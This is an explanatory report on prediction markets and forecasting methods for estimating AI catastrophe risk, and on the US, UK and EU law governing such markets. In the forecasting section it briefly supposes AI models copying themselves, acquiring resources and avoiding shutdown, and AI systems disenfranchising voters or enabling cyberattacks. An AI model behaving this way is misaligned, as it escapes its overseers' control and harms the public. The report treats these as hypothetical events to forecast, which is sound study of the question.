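The lender gains on average if the true probability is lower than the figure shown. A borrower who is certain to repay gains if the true probability is higher than the figure for certain repayment. At a 2% return and a 10% risk of default, the 2017 bet makes sense for both sides if the lender puts the probability below 28% and the borrower puts it above 35%.

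Even those limits depend on what credit the borrower can get. Even someone who thinks extinction is impossible should accept Caplan's terms if any other loan would cost them more than 5.5% above inflation. Colbourn agreed to a much higher rate, equal to about 21% a year. When commenters told him he could borrow more cheaply, he replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He also said his main motive was to show that he took the danger seriously. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year but expected only 90% of the bet's possible benefit, so nearly all of his doubt was about whether he would be paid.

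Such bets remain rare. Caplan (2026) says in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him until 2026, when Colbourn took $250 and agreed to pay back $500 plus inflation in 2030.

An exchange could not easily run a market in these bets, because it would need security for the debt. If Yudkowsky had received $100 but deposited $200 to guarantee repayment, he would have had $100 less to spend before the end. A borrower could avoid this by pledging property he can go on using, such as a house. One commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 on those terms, but Colbourn had heard that such a contract would not be enforceable. Without security, a sponsor offering $100 now for $200 later would mostly attract people who need cash or don't intend to repay.

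### Interest rates as a signal

Ordinary loans would also go unpaid after extinction, so interest rates should in theory contain some information about the risk. People who expected to die soon would save less and borrow more, which would push rates up. In a simple model, a 1% annual chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate that savers demand.

People who expect AI to make them rich would also save less and borrow more, so a rise in long-term rates could reflect hope or fear about AI, or something unrelated such as government borrowing. Fear of extinction also affects rates only if people change how much they spend, because an investor choosing between shares and bonds can ignore an event that would make both worthless. Caplan says he has never met anyone who expects AI to end the world and claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the time left. If few such people borrow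 more, rates will hardly reflect their beliefs. A sponsor can read interest rates for free, but spending $100,000 would not make them more informative.

### Contracts on warning events

A more practical solution is to trade on an event that would happen while markets still work, as the capability contract does. It is hard to choose an event that would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

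The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has tried to find such events. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent records in past forecasting tournaments) and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how much it would change their probability that AI causes extinction by 2100. The questions that would settle by 2030 were on average nine times more informative than popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

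The questions were still not very informative. The researchers scored each one as a percentage of the most a question could reveal. One of the best scored 3.6%. It asked whether, by 2030, AI systems somewhere would do something like shut at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. The best popular question scored 0.3%.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. In a 2024 interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *#200 – Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says the worried group initially put the risk at 25% and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. The best short-term question was expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap by 2030. The skeptics said their estimate would rise tenfold,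 to 1%, if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

The sponsor must also estimate the chance of extinction with and without the warning event, because the market can't supply either number. Suppose a warning contract trades at 10 cents. A sponsor who puts these chances at 20% and 1% gets an overall risk of 2.9%. Another who puts them at 5% and 0.1% gets 0.6% from the same price. The price also doesn't measure the risk of a catastrophe that arrives without the warning. The market is therefore most useful to a sponsor who would act on the warning event itself, for example by paying for better network security.

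### Conditional contracts

A sponsor may care more about what would reduce a danger than about its size, and conditional contracts seem to offer a way to find out. The exchange opens one market on whether a disaster will happen if a safety law passes and another on whether it will happen if the law doesn't pass. The sponsor compares the two prices, and the exchange refunds all trades in the market whose condition fails.

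Comparing the two contracts' prices can mislead. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is on a dangerous path. The law has an 80% chance of passing if AI is on that path and a 10% chance if it is on a safe one, where no disaster can occur. On the dangerous path, the law cuts the chance of disaster from 30% to 15%. The contract that assumes the law passes should trade at 10 cents, and the one that assumes it doesn't should trade at 1.6 cents. A reader might conclude that the law causes disasters, but the prices differ this way because the law passes mostly when AI is on a dangerous path.

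Choosing at random whether to act would fix this, as in the random audits described earlier, but no government will decide by lottery whether to pass a safety law. Making contracts conditional on a law also doesn't solve the missing payoff, since a contract that pays if humanity goes extinct is worthless whether or not the law passes.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) avoids the problem by asking forecasters to imagine that a policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how various policies would change American deaths from COVID-19 under these assumptions. Nobody can observe the answer to such a question, so the researchers needed another way to pay for good forecasts.

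### Paying forecasters to predict each other

One solution, called reciprocal scoring, divides forecasters into separate groups and pays each person according to how close she comes to the median answer of another group. If she expects the others to look for the truth, her best strategy is to look for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that this makes the truth the natural answer for forecasters to converge on. The same is usually true of Polymarket's UMA votes.

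There are other such points. Karger and colleagues give an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any research, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modeling. In each case, no forecaster gains by changing their answer alone. This is no longer true of the first two answers if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always works hard, the prize is large enough, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number.

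Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using private information, because a forecaster can expect a better score if she leaves out what the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But they may all be unable to find a secret held inside an AI lab, so the method is a poor way to get employees to disclose what they know. Friends in different groups could also agree on their answers in advance.

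The evidence that reciprocal scoring can work comes from an experiment in June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten short-term quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They offered some people prizes for accuracy, others for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the rest by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure that covered the whole range of each forecast, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy.

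This result carries over only partly to extinction. The questions were about ordinary events with plenty of public data. The superforecasters on the panel were also competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so people who tried to match them were aiming at forecasts made with an incentive to be accurate. With extinction, neither group's rewards can depend on the real outcome.

### Peer prediction

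Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, which pays people by comparing their reports. Wang and Yu describe a basic version from 2005 that rewards people for how well their reports predict someone else's.

Suppose two engineers, Alice and Bob, each review a model's safety and privately find it worrying or reassuring. The sponsor knows that Alice has a 40% chance of being worried, and that Bob has a 70% chance of being worried if Alice is worried and a 20% chance if she is reassured. When Alice reports, the sponsor uses the probability that matches her report to forecast Bob's report. It pays her $1,000 plus $1,000 times the natural logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to what Bob reported.

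If Alice is worried and Bob is honest, she expects to earn $389 by telling the truth and to lose $194 by lying. If she is reassured, she also does best by telling the truth. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither engineer gains by being the only one to lie.

However, the two engineers can earn more by lying together. Honest engineers earn $455 each on average, but if both always report that the model is reassuring, each earns $777 and neither has a reason to stop. Wang and Yu describe newer designs in which honest reporting earns the highest total payment, although reversing every report can earn just as much. Many designs also require the sponsor to know how the two engineers' findings are related or to learn it from many similar tasks, and there is no large set of similar tasks for human extinction.

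### Markets that settle on their own forecasts

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) combines peer prediction with the LMSR. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of ending. The final forecast takes the place of the outcome, so a contract pays 15 cents if that forecast is 15%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead of a score.

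A forecaster who moves the probability from q₀ to q receives

b[r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))],

where r is the final forecast. With b at $33,400, someone who moves the price from 5% to 20% earns about $2,100 if the market ends at 15% and loses about $3,100 if it ends at 5%. The sponsor's loss cap is the same as in an ordinary LMSR market, plus the flat fees.

A forecaster might want to mislead later forecasters, since their views will determine her pay. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that she won't gain by doing so if enough people with independent evidence follow her, because their evidence outweighs her influence. Unlike reciprocal scoring, the design can reward her for private information, provided that later forecasters believe her report.

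The proof makes strong assumptions. Forecasters must be rational and indifferent to risk, start from the same prior beliefs, and know all this about each other. Different evidence must lead them to different probabilities. Their pieces of evidence must also be independent given the truth, and each must carry some minimum of information without being conclusive. AI experts read many of the same papers, so their evidence is unlikely to be independent. They may not share prior beliefs either, since the adversarial collaboration's participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and their views hardly converged.

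The market also has equilibria in which forecasters report falsely. They have some reason to avoid all repeating the opening price, since nobody would earn anything, but they could all agree to reverse their reports. Open entry adds another risk, because the proof assumes that each person makes only one forecast. A lab with many accounts could use an early one to push the price down and later ones to hold it there. In an ordinary market the lab would lose money if the event happened, but here a false final forecast makes the early account's trade profitable.

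Srinivasan and colleagues say that the most important next step is to test the design on real people. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an accidental trial, a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which its organizers settled on final prices because the replications took too long. The prices were right 75% of the time, but this is weak evidence because the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their pay. Apart from this trial, the review finds no reason to expect an ordinary market settled on its own price to work, and it compares such a market to a bubble.

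### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest use of such scoring on human extinction so far was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, debated them and earned bonuses for persuading each other. In the interview with Rodriguez, Karger explains that the organizers set money aside to reward accuracy on short-term questions in 2024 and 2030. For extinction, they asked participants for their own estimates, with no reward for accuracy, and then paid them for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

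Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. According to Karger, the report mainly used the unrewarded estimates, so the tournament's best-known numbers did not come from reciprocal scoring.

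The rewarded answers also showed that people who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Their judgement may be worse in general, or people with unusual views may just find the majority hard to predict. In either case, a scheme that paid for agreement would penalize them even if they were right about AI.

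The wording of a question can also change the answer enormously. In a separate survey, members of the public put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%. After seeing the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, the same people gave a median of one in 15 million. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Forecasters paid to match each other would have a strong incentive to follow any numbers the organizers had shown them.

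By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear relationship with their views on extinction.

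That last finding is a problem for reciprocal scoring, which relies on choosing panels with good records. A sponsor could spend $100,000 on two such panels and get very different answers depending on whether it recruited superforecasters or experts, and it would have no record of accuracy to help it decide which to believe. The next large group of tournament questions settles in 2030 and may show whether people who forecast well over eight years also hold distinctive views on extinction.

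## Where such a market may lawfully operate

The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC exclusive authority over futures and swaps that trade on registered exchanges. The Act defines swaps to include contracts whose payment depends on an event with "a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A model that can break into company networks has obvious consequences for those companies and their insurers, so the capability contract very probably qualifies as a swap. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule the agency proposed in June, explains that anyone offering such contracts to the general public must register as an exchange.

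A US sponsor can therefore use an already registered exchange, go offshore, seek an exemption, or design a market in which nobody stakes money.

### A registered exchange

Kalshi or another registered exchange could list the sponsor's contract without waiting for permission. According to Proskauer's *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Event Contracts*, an exchange may list an event contract once it has certified that the contract complies with the law. Traders could then stake the substantial sums that the capability contract needs.

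These exchanges use order books, so the sponsor would run the LMSR as a program that posts ordinary orders. With a $100,000 cap and a 5% opening price, the program would offer about 6,400 contracts between 5 and 6 cents, but only about 1,300 between 50 and 51 cents. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Futures Reporting Regime for Event Contracts* reports that CFTC staff have required traders to put up full collateral for event contracts. That requirement suits the LMSR because the sponsor knows its largest possible loss in advance. If the exchange didn't offset the program's buy orders against its sell orders, the sponsor would have to deposit about $101,700. It might also need an exemption from the exchange's limit on each member's position.

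Persuading an exchange to list such a market may be the harder task. Kalshi's usual fee per contract has been 0.07 × p × (1 − p), where p is the price in dollars. At that rate, a researcher who moved the capability contract from 5% to 60% would pay about $1,300 in fees. That wouldn't cover much legal work, so the exchange might ask the sponsor to pay for the listing as well as the subsidy.

The exchange must also by law list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. One engineer at the evaluator could change the result of the capability contract, so the exchange would want the safeguards described earlier, such as using a finished model and an evaluator that forbids its staff to trade.

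### Offshore and blockchain platforms

An automated market maker is easiest to run on a blockchain, where anyone can publish a program that holds the subsidy and quotes prices. Doing so costs little and needs no exchange's approval, but the duty to register still applies if Americans can trade. In 2022 Polymarket paid the CFTC a $1.4 million penalty for offering event contracts without registering, and agreed to stop offering them to Americans. A year later the CFTC won a judgment against Ooki DAO, a group of token holders who ran a trading protocol on a blockchain.

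A US sponsor could ask a foreign organization to run the market and exclude Americans. But this would exclude many of the people who know most about leading AI models, because they work in the United States. Some would get around the block, but a sponsor that relied on them would be encouraging people to break the platform's rules and perhaps the law. It is also unclear whether a US sponsor may subsidize a market in which it could not legally trade.

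### Small academic markets

CFTC staff sometimes issue a no-action letter, a promise not to recommend enforcement against a project that stays within stated limits. The University of Iowa has run small political and economic markets under such letters since the 1990s, with a limit of $500 per trader. PredictIt, a political market that began as a project of a New Zealand university, received a letter in 2014 that let each trader put up to $850 into a contract and allowed up to 5,000 traders per contract. In 2025 staff raised the dollar limit to $3,500 and removed the limit on the number of traders.

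These limits would badly weaken the capability contract. Raising its price from 5% to 60% takes $28,900, so at least 58 people would have to stake $500 each, or nine people $3,500 each. Cutting b would reduce the sum needed, but it would also reduce the reward for investigation.

A letter covers only the arrangements that the applicant described, so the request should explain the automated market maker and who bears its losses. Staff can also withdraw a letter, as they did with PredictIt's in 2022. That market survived only because its supporters sued and won a temporary court order. A university would probably need months of legal work to get a letter, and the resulting market would be too small to pay for serious tests. Such a market might still suit a sponsor that wants to find out whether traders can understand AI contracts at all.

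### Play money and forecasting contests

Most US states define gambling as paying for a chance to win a prize. A site that gives traders free play money and awards prizes to the most successful doesn't require them to pay. Manifold, a play-money site, has long used an automated market maker, so the sponsor could run the LMSR there or on a similar site without limiting how much play money people can bet. The sponsor would pay for the prizes and for running the site.

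A prize for the top finisher can discourage honest trading. Suppose 100 contestants all think the capability contract has a 5% chance of paying, and whoever finishes with the most play money gets $10,000. If they all trade honestly, each has about a 1% chance of winning, worth $100. A contestant who instead puts everything on yes wins if the event happens, a 5% chance worth $500. The sponsor can reduce this problem by combining many questions or by paying in proportion to each contestant's profit.

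Selling play money that winners can exchange for cash would bring the legal problem back. From the start of 2026, California banned online sweepstakes games that simulate gambling with two linked currencies, and several other states have passed similar laws.

In a forecasting contest, people report probabilities without staking anything. This is the least expensive way to operate legally, and Metaculus and other organizations have run such contests openly for years. The definition of a swap doesn't mention a stake, so read literally it could cover a prize that depends on an event, but the CFTC has not treated ordinary forecasting contests as exchanges.

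The sponsor could still score the forecasts with the LMSR by giving contestants money to lose. For example, it could give $1,000 of credit to each of 50 chosen forecasters and cap its losses in the market at the other $50,000. A forecaster who used all her credit could raise the price from 5% to 10.5%, and would gain $12,400 if the event happened. The sponsor could never spend more than $100,000, but forecasters who did nothing would keep their $1,000. Because forecasters could exchange the credit for cash, this design looks more like a swap than an ordinary contest does, and the sponsor should get legal advice before using it.

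### The special rule

Even a registered exchange can't list every event contract. In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC power to block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity unlawful under federal or state law, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Lawyers call this the special rule. The law firm Cahill notes that the CFTC's 2011 regulation banned all five categories without defining them or requiring the statute's public-interest analysis, which led to repeated disputes.

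The best-known dispute was over elections. The CFTC blocked Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress in 2023, and a federal judge ruled in 2024 that elections were neither gaming nor unlawful activity. The agency dropped its appeal in May 2025, after the change of president, according to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm.

On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a replacement for the 2011 regulation. Under the final version, described in EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the CFTC first asks whether a contract's settlement depends on an event in one of the listed activities. If so, it weighs the contract's value for hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation, unreliable settlement, misuse of confidential information and strain on the exchange's compliance systems. It expects the overwhelming majority of contracts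 that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war to fail this test.

The CFTC must begin any review within 10 days of the contract's listing. The exchange receives the CFTC's written concerns by day 15 of the review and may reply by day 30. Its reply may include changes to the contract. Staff may make a recommendation by day 60, the exchange may answer it by day 70, and the Commission may issue an order by day 90. Only the exchange can request or agree to an extension. If the Commission issues no order in time, the contract may stay listed.

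A sponsor could open with a small subsidy and add the rest after the tenth day, when the risk of a review under this rule has passed. The contract should also state what happens if the CFTC blocks it. Refunding everyone would be safer than settling at the last price, because traders who saw a ban coming could push that price in their favor.

The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, so it can't apply before February 2027. Until then, the 2011 regulation remains in force. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) quotes the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, calling the new rule a "durable, transparent framework". But he cast the only recorded vote on the June proposal, and a Commission with different members could rewrite the rule.

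### AI contracts under the rule

The June proposal included examples of contracts that would and would not involve a listed activity. The table classifies several AI contracts based on these examples. Because the examples come from the proposal, an exchange should check the classifications against the final text.

| The contract pays if | Likely treatment | Closest example in the June proposal |
|---|---|---|
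| An evaluator reports that a model completed the network-attack exercise (the capability contract) | Outside the special rule | None, but the test is lawful |
| A listed source finds that a lab released a model before finishing its tests (the practice contract) | Probably outside | A conviction for securities fraud |
| A lab breaks California's AI safety law | Inside, as unlawful activity | A murder |
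| An AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down a power grid for a day | Inside, and very likely to fail | A politically motivated cyberattack on electricity transmission |
| A foreign power grid fails for a day, whatever the cause | Inside, unless the terms exclude attacks | A foreign leader leaving office for any reason |
| Official figures show more than a set number of AI-enabled intrusions nationwide in a year | Inside, but may pass | Crime rates in a general area |
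| The government orders power companies to adopt new defenses against AI | Outside | New airport screening procedures |

The practice contract is a borderline case. The proposal does not treat a contract on a fraud conviction as involving unlawful activity, because it settles on a court's judgment, which is lawful even though the fraud was not. By the same reasoning, an auditor's finding that a lab skipped its tests is lawful even if the lab's conduct was not. However, the proposal treats a contract on a cyberattack as involving terrorism even when settlement requires a government agency to attribute the attack. That contract pays only if the attack happened, whereas the practice contract pays on the auditor's finding alone. The exchange should not add wording that also requires a breach of the law.

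If the CFTC did apply the special rule to the practice contract, the sponsor's reason for wanting the contract would count against it. Under the proposed factors, a contract is more likely to fail when the only people with useful knowledge cannot legally trade on it. Most of the people who know whether a lab finished its tests work there and owe it a duty of confidentiality. The CFTC would have to weigh this against the public value of the information. An exchange could help its case by banning the lab's staff, but that would leave few traders who know the answer.

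A contract on an AI-enabled attack faces stronger objections. The CFTC argued in June that planners of an attack could buy "no" to make it look unlikely, that people who learn of a plot should tell the authorities instead of trading, and that the payout could encourage someone to carry out the attack. With the same b as the capability contract, buying enough "no" to push the probability from 5% to 1% would cost the planners $53,700 if their attack succeeded. But a government could easily afford that, and a small criminal group might prefer to buy "yes" and collect from the sponsor.

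Excluding attacks from a broader contract would meet the legal requirements but remove most of the information the sponsor wants. A contract on yearly attack totals is more promising. The CFTC's proposal favors contracts on overall crime rates, which can help insurers and planners without rewarding any particular crime. Such a contract would not warn the sponsor of a single catastrophic attack, but it could show whether traders expected AI to make ordinary hacking more common.

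### Swaps and the states

Many states regard event contracts, especially those on sports, as gambling that needs a state license. The CFTC and the exchanges reply that the contracts are swaps and that federal law overrides state law. States are unlikely to target AI contracts first, but they could make the same argument against them. New York's criminal law, for example, defines gambling to include staking something of value on a future event outside the person's control. A sponsor whose program sells contracts to anyone who wants them could look more like a bookmaker than a bettor.

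Courts have disagreed about whether states may regulate these exchanges. The June proposal cites a 2026 decision in a case between Kalshi and New Jersey, in which a federal appeals court said that Congress had created the CFTC to replace a patchwork of state regulation. Federal judges in Maryland and Nevada had sided with the states in 2025. The CFTC has openly supported the exchanges. According to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, in February 2026 the agency withdrew a staff warning about state lawsuits over sports contracts and filed a brief with another appeals court asserting its exclusive authority.

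In October the CFTC issued two measures on the definition of a swap. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*, reported that one excluded licensed sportsbooks' bets and took effect on publication. The other, still a proposal, would add event contracts to the definition. According to Newsroom America, a news site, the proposal would cover subjects including sport, politics, culture and weather. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the aim as putting prediction markets beyond the reach of the states.

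The proposal would strengthen the exchanges' position, but courts can reject an agency's reading of a statute. For now, the sponsor should ask the exchange which states it serves and what would happen to open contracts if a court ordered it to stop serving one of them. An AI contract with thirty informed traders could lose much of its value if the exchange had to exclude California.

### Traders' names

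A registered exchange is also a poor place for anonymous disclosure. The CFTC approved a reporting rule for event contracts on November 23, 2026. Exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The CFTC's July proposal set a default reporting level of 25 contracts. At 5 cents each, 25 contracts cost $1.25, so if the final rule applies that level to AI contracts, almost any serious position will be reportable.

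The reports go to the regulator, not the trader's employer, but they make it easier for investigators to connect a well-timed trade with a lab's payroll. This should deter employees who would misuse confidential information. It may also deter employees whose trades are lawful but who fear losing their jobs. A blockchain platform offers more privacy but has the legal problems described above.

### Contracts on a listed lab

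Some AI contracts may fall under securities law instead. The CFTC's exclusive authority does not extend to security-based swaps, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates. These include swaps on an event relating to a single issuer of securities, if the event directly affects the issuer's financial statements, condition or obligations. The general public may trade them only on a national securities exchange, so an ordinary event-contract exchange couldn't offer them.

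The answer depends on how directly the event affects the company's finances, not on whether its shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's do. The same test applies to unlisted labs, because a private company that has sold shares to investors is also an issuer.

A contract on Anthropic's quarterly revenue or on the size of a fine would be risky, since both would appear in its accounts. The capability contract looks much safer, because an evaluator's report on a Claude model might move the share price, but only if customers, investors or regulators reacted to it. The practice contract falls between these two. A finding that the lab released a model too early has no automatic financial effect, but a court could make the finding and impose a penalty in the same judgment. California's penalty of up to $1 million is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size, but the statutory definition sets no minimum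 amount.

The sponsor can reduce the risk by basing the payout only on the finding of fact, not on any penalty, revenue or share price. It should still expect an exchange to consult the SEC before listing a contract on one named company. If the lab is publicly traded, an informed trader could also profit by selling its shares short before bad news, in a far larger market than any sponsor is likely to create.

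### The Policy Analysis Market

A lawful market can still fail for political reasons. In 2003 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was funding the Policy Analysis Market, which would have let people trade on political, economic and military conditions in eight Middle Eastern countries. Hanson, who invented the LMSR, helped design it. The organizers planned to register traders from August 1 and begin trading in October.

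On July 28 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project at a press conference as a market in terrorism and atrocities. They pointed to sample screens on its website that mentioned the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. The organizers had included these as examples of miscellaneous questions, and most of the planned contracts concerned broader measures such as economic growth and political instability. The Pentagon canceled the project the next day. John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible, announced his resignation within days.

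Nobody had made a trade, so we can't tell from the episode whether the market would have forecast well. After the project was cancelled, Hanson studied hundreds of press articles about it and found that the better-informed ones tended to be more favorable. Seven years after the cancellation, Congress put terrorism, assassination and war on the special rule's list.

The sponsor of an AI risk market could provoke the same reaction with one careless example. The capability contract pays when a test reveals a danger, which is much easier to defend than paying when people are hurt. A government sponsor is the most exposed to criticism because critics can say taxpayers are funding the bets. It might do better to pay for a forecasting contest on the same question, though the incentives would be weaker.

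### Britain and the European Union

British law treats most event contracts as bets. The Gambling Act 2005 covers bets on whether something is true as well as on whether something will happen, so it would cover the practice contract even though the lab's conduct is in the past. Betting exchanges already operate under licenses from the Gambling Commission. An exchange that only matches customers needs a betting intermediary license, but a company whose automated market maker takes the other side of every trade would probably need a general betting license. Britain's financial regulator has banned the sale of binary options (contracts that pay a fixed sum or nothing) to ordinary consumers since 2019, so the company couldn't sell them the contract as a financial product instead.

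A British sponsor could offer prizes for forecasts of AISI's results without a gambling license if entry were free, because the act treats a competition to predict events as betting only if people must pay to enter.

The European Union has no common gambling license, and each member state sets its own rules. The EU's securities regulator temporarily banned the sale of binary options to consumers in 2018, and national regulators then replaced the ban with their own. Several countries, including Belgium, Poland and Romania, have blocked Polymarket as unlicensed gambling. A cash market open to the whole EU would therefore need legal advice in up to 27 countries, which could easily use up a $100,000 budget before trading began.

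## Lab employees: trading on inside knowledge or reporting it for a reward

Suppose an engineer works on safety testing at the lab named in the practice contract. She knows that customers got access to the model before she had finished one of the promised tests. The contract pays only if a listed source establishes this in time, and she puts the chance of that at 20%.

The market price is 10 cents, with a $100,000 loss cap. She has $5,000 to spend, which would raise the price to just under 20 cents and earn her a profit of $29,600 if there is a finding. Her expected profit is $1,900, as calculated earlier, but it would rise to $22,700 if she also sent her evidence to the California attorney general and this raised the chance of a finding to 80%. The subsidy therefore pays her most if she trades first and reports afterwards, although US law generally treats such a trade as fraud while protecting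 the report.

### When trading on a secret is fraud

The CFTC adopted its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, in 2011 and modeled it on the SEC's rule against securities fraud. Gesmer Updegrove's *CFTC Targets Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket* explains that the rule covers trading on material nonpublic information "in breach of a pre-existing duty". The US Supreme Court accepted this theory, known as misappropriation, for securities in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), holding that someone who secretly trades on confidential information defrauds whoever entrusted them with it.

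The lab would therefore be the victim of the engineer's trade. The sponsor loses the money willingly, but this gives the engineer no defense, because she owes her duty to the lab and the sponsor can't waive it.

The Hedge Fund Journal's *CFTC Brings (and Settles) Its First Insider-Trading Case* says that duty can come from another law or rule, an agreement or an understanding, among other sources, so an ordinary confidentiality agreement would probably be enough. To break the rule, she must also have a guilty state of mind, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Enforcement Director Miller Announces Enforcement Priorities* (2026), which summarizes a speech by David Miller, the CFTC's director of enforcement. Passing the secret to someone else can also break the rule, so she can't get around her shortage of cash by tipping off a richer friend.

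People may trade on information that belongs to them. The lawyers Yatter, Datta and Sinsheimer explain that commodity markets have long depended on this, because they exist partly to let businesses use private knowledge to protect themselves against risk. A farmer who knows that her crop has failed can buy futures before anyone else finds out. Miller has confirmed that the same principle applies to prediction markets. A researcher who pays for her own tests of a public model can normally trade the capability contract on the results, unless she has promised to keep them secret.

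In the practice contract, the misappropriation rule stops the engineer from trading on the fact that the lab's test was late, but it doesn't stop the lab, which owns that information. A lab that wanted to look safe could push the price from 10 cents to 1 cent by buying $100,000 of "no" contracts. If the chance of a finding is 20%, it would lose about $16,700 on average. Trading to create a false price could break the separate rules against manipulation, but a lab that had finished its tests could argue that it was only trading on what it knew.

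### The February 2026 advisory

The CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory on prediction markets on February 25, 2026, after Kalshi had punished two traders (text reproduced in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory*, 2026). One was a political candidate who bet on his own candidacy. Kalshi fined him $2,000, took back $246 and suspended him for five years. The other edited videos for a YouTube channel and traded on a market about that channel, probably knowing what unreleased videos would contain. He gave up $5,398 in profits, paid a $15,000 penalty and was suspended for two years.

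The advisory says both traders may have broken federal law as well as Kalshi's rules, and that the CFTC can pursue such cases itself. It also says exchanges have an independent duty to watch for prohibited trades.

The engineer's case is most like the editor's, but the candidate's is also relevant because Kalshi bars anyone with direct or indirect influence over an outcome from trading on it. The engineer's evidence could decide whether the attorney general finds a breach, so Kalshi might suspend her even if the lab didn't object to her trade.

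### Two criminal cases

Prosecutors say Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army Special Forces soldier, helped plan the raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) reports that he allegedly spent about $33,934 on 13 trades in the week before the raid and made about $409,881. He has pleaded not guilty.

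Baker Botts' *CFTC Brings First of Its Kind Insider Trading Action* describes the three legal theories in the CFTC's civil case against him. The first is that he misappropriated information in violation of Rule 180.1, breaching duties that included a nondisclosure agreement. The other two rely on the "Eddie Murphy rule", a law nicknamed after the actor's film about trading on a stolen crop report. It bars federal employees from using nonpublic government information for personal gain in these markets, and bars anyone from stealing such information to trade on. The law would apply to staff of CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, if they traded the capability contract before publishing their report.

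Jury selection began on December 7, 2026, in what ABC News calls the first insider trading trial involving a prediction market. Van Dyke's lawyers argued that his contracts were not swaps, but they failed to get the case dismissed. According to Tupikova (2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*), the trial will have to settle that question. Prosecutors argue that contracts on Maduro's capture are "inherently economic" and so count as swaps even after unfavorable rulings from two appeals courts (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). Van Dyke also plans to argue that people did not widely regard such trades by soldiers as illegal.

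The second case is much closer to the engineer's position because the information belonged to a technology company. Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, allegedly used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" to see which searches would top the company's list for 2025. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. He faces charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, which carry maximum sentences of 10, 20 and 20 years respectively. The CFTC sued him on May 27, 2026, the same day he was charged.

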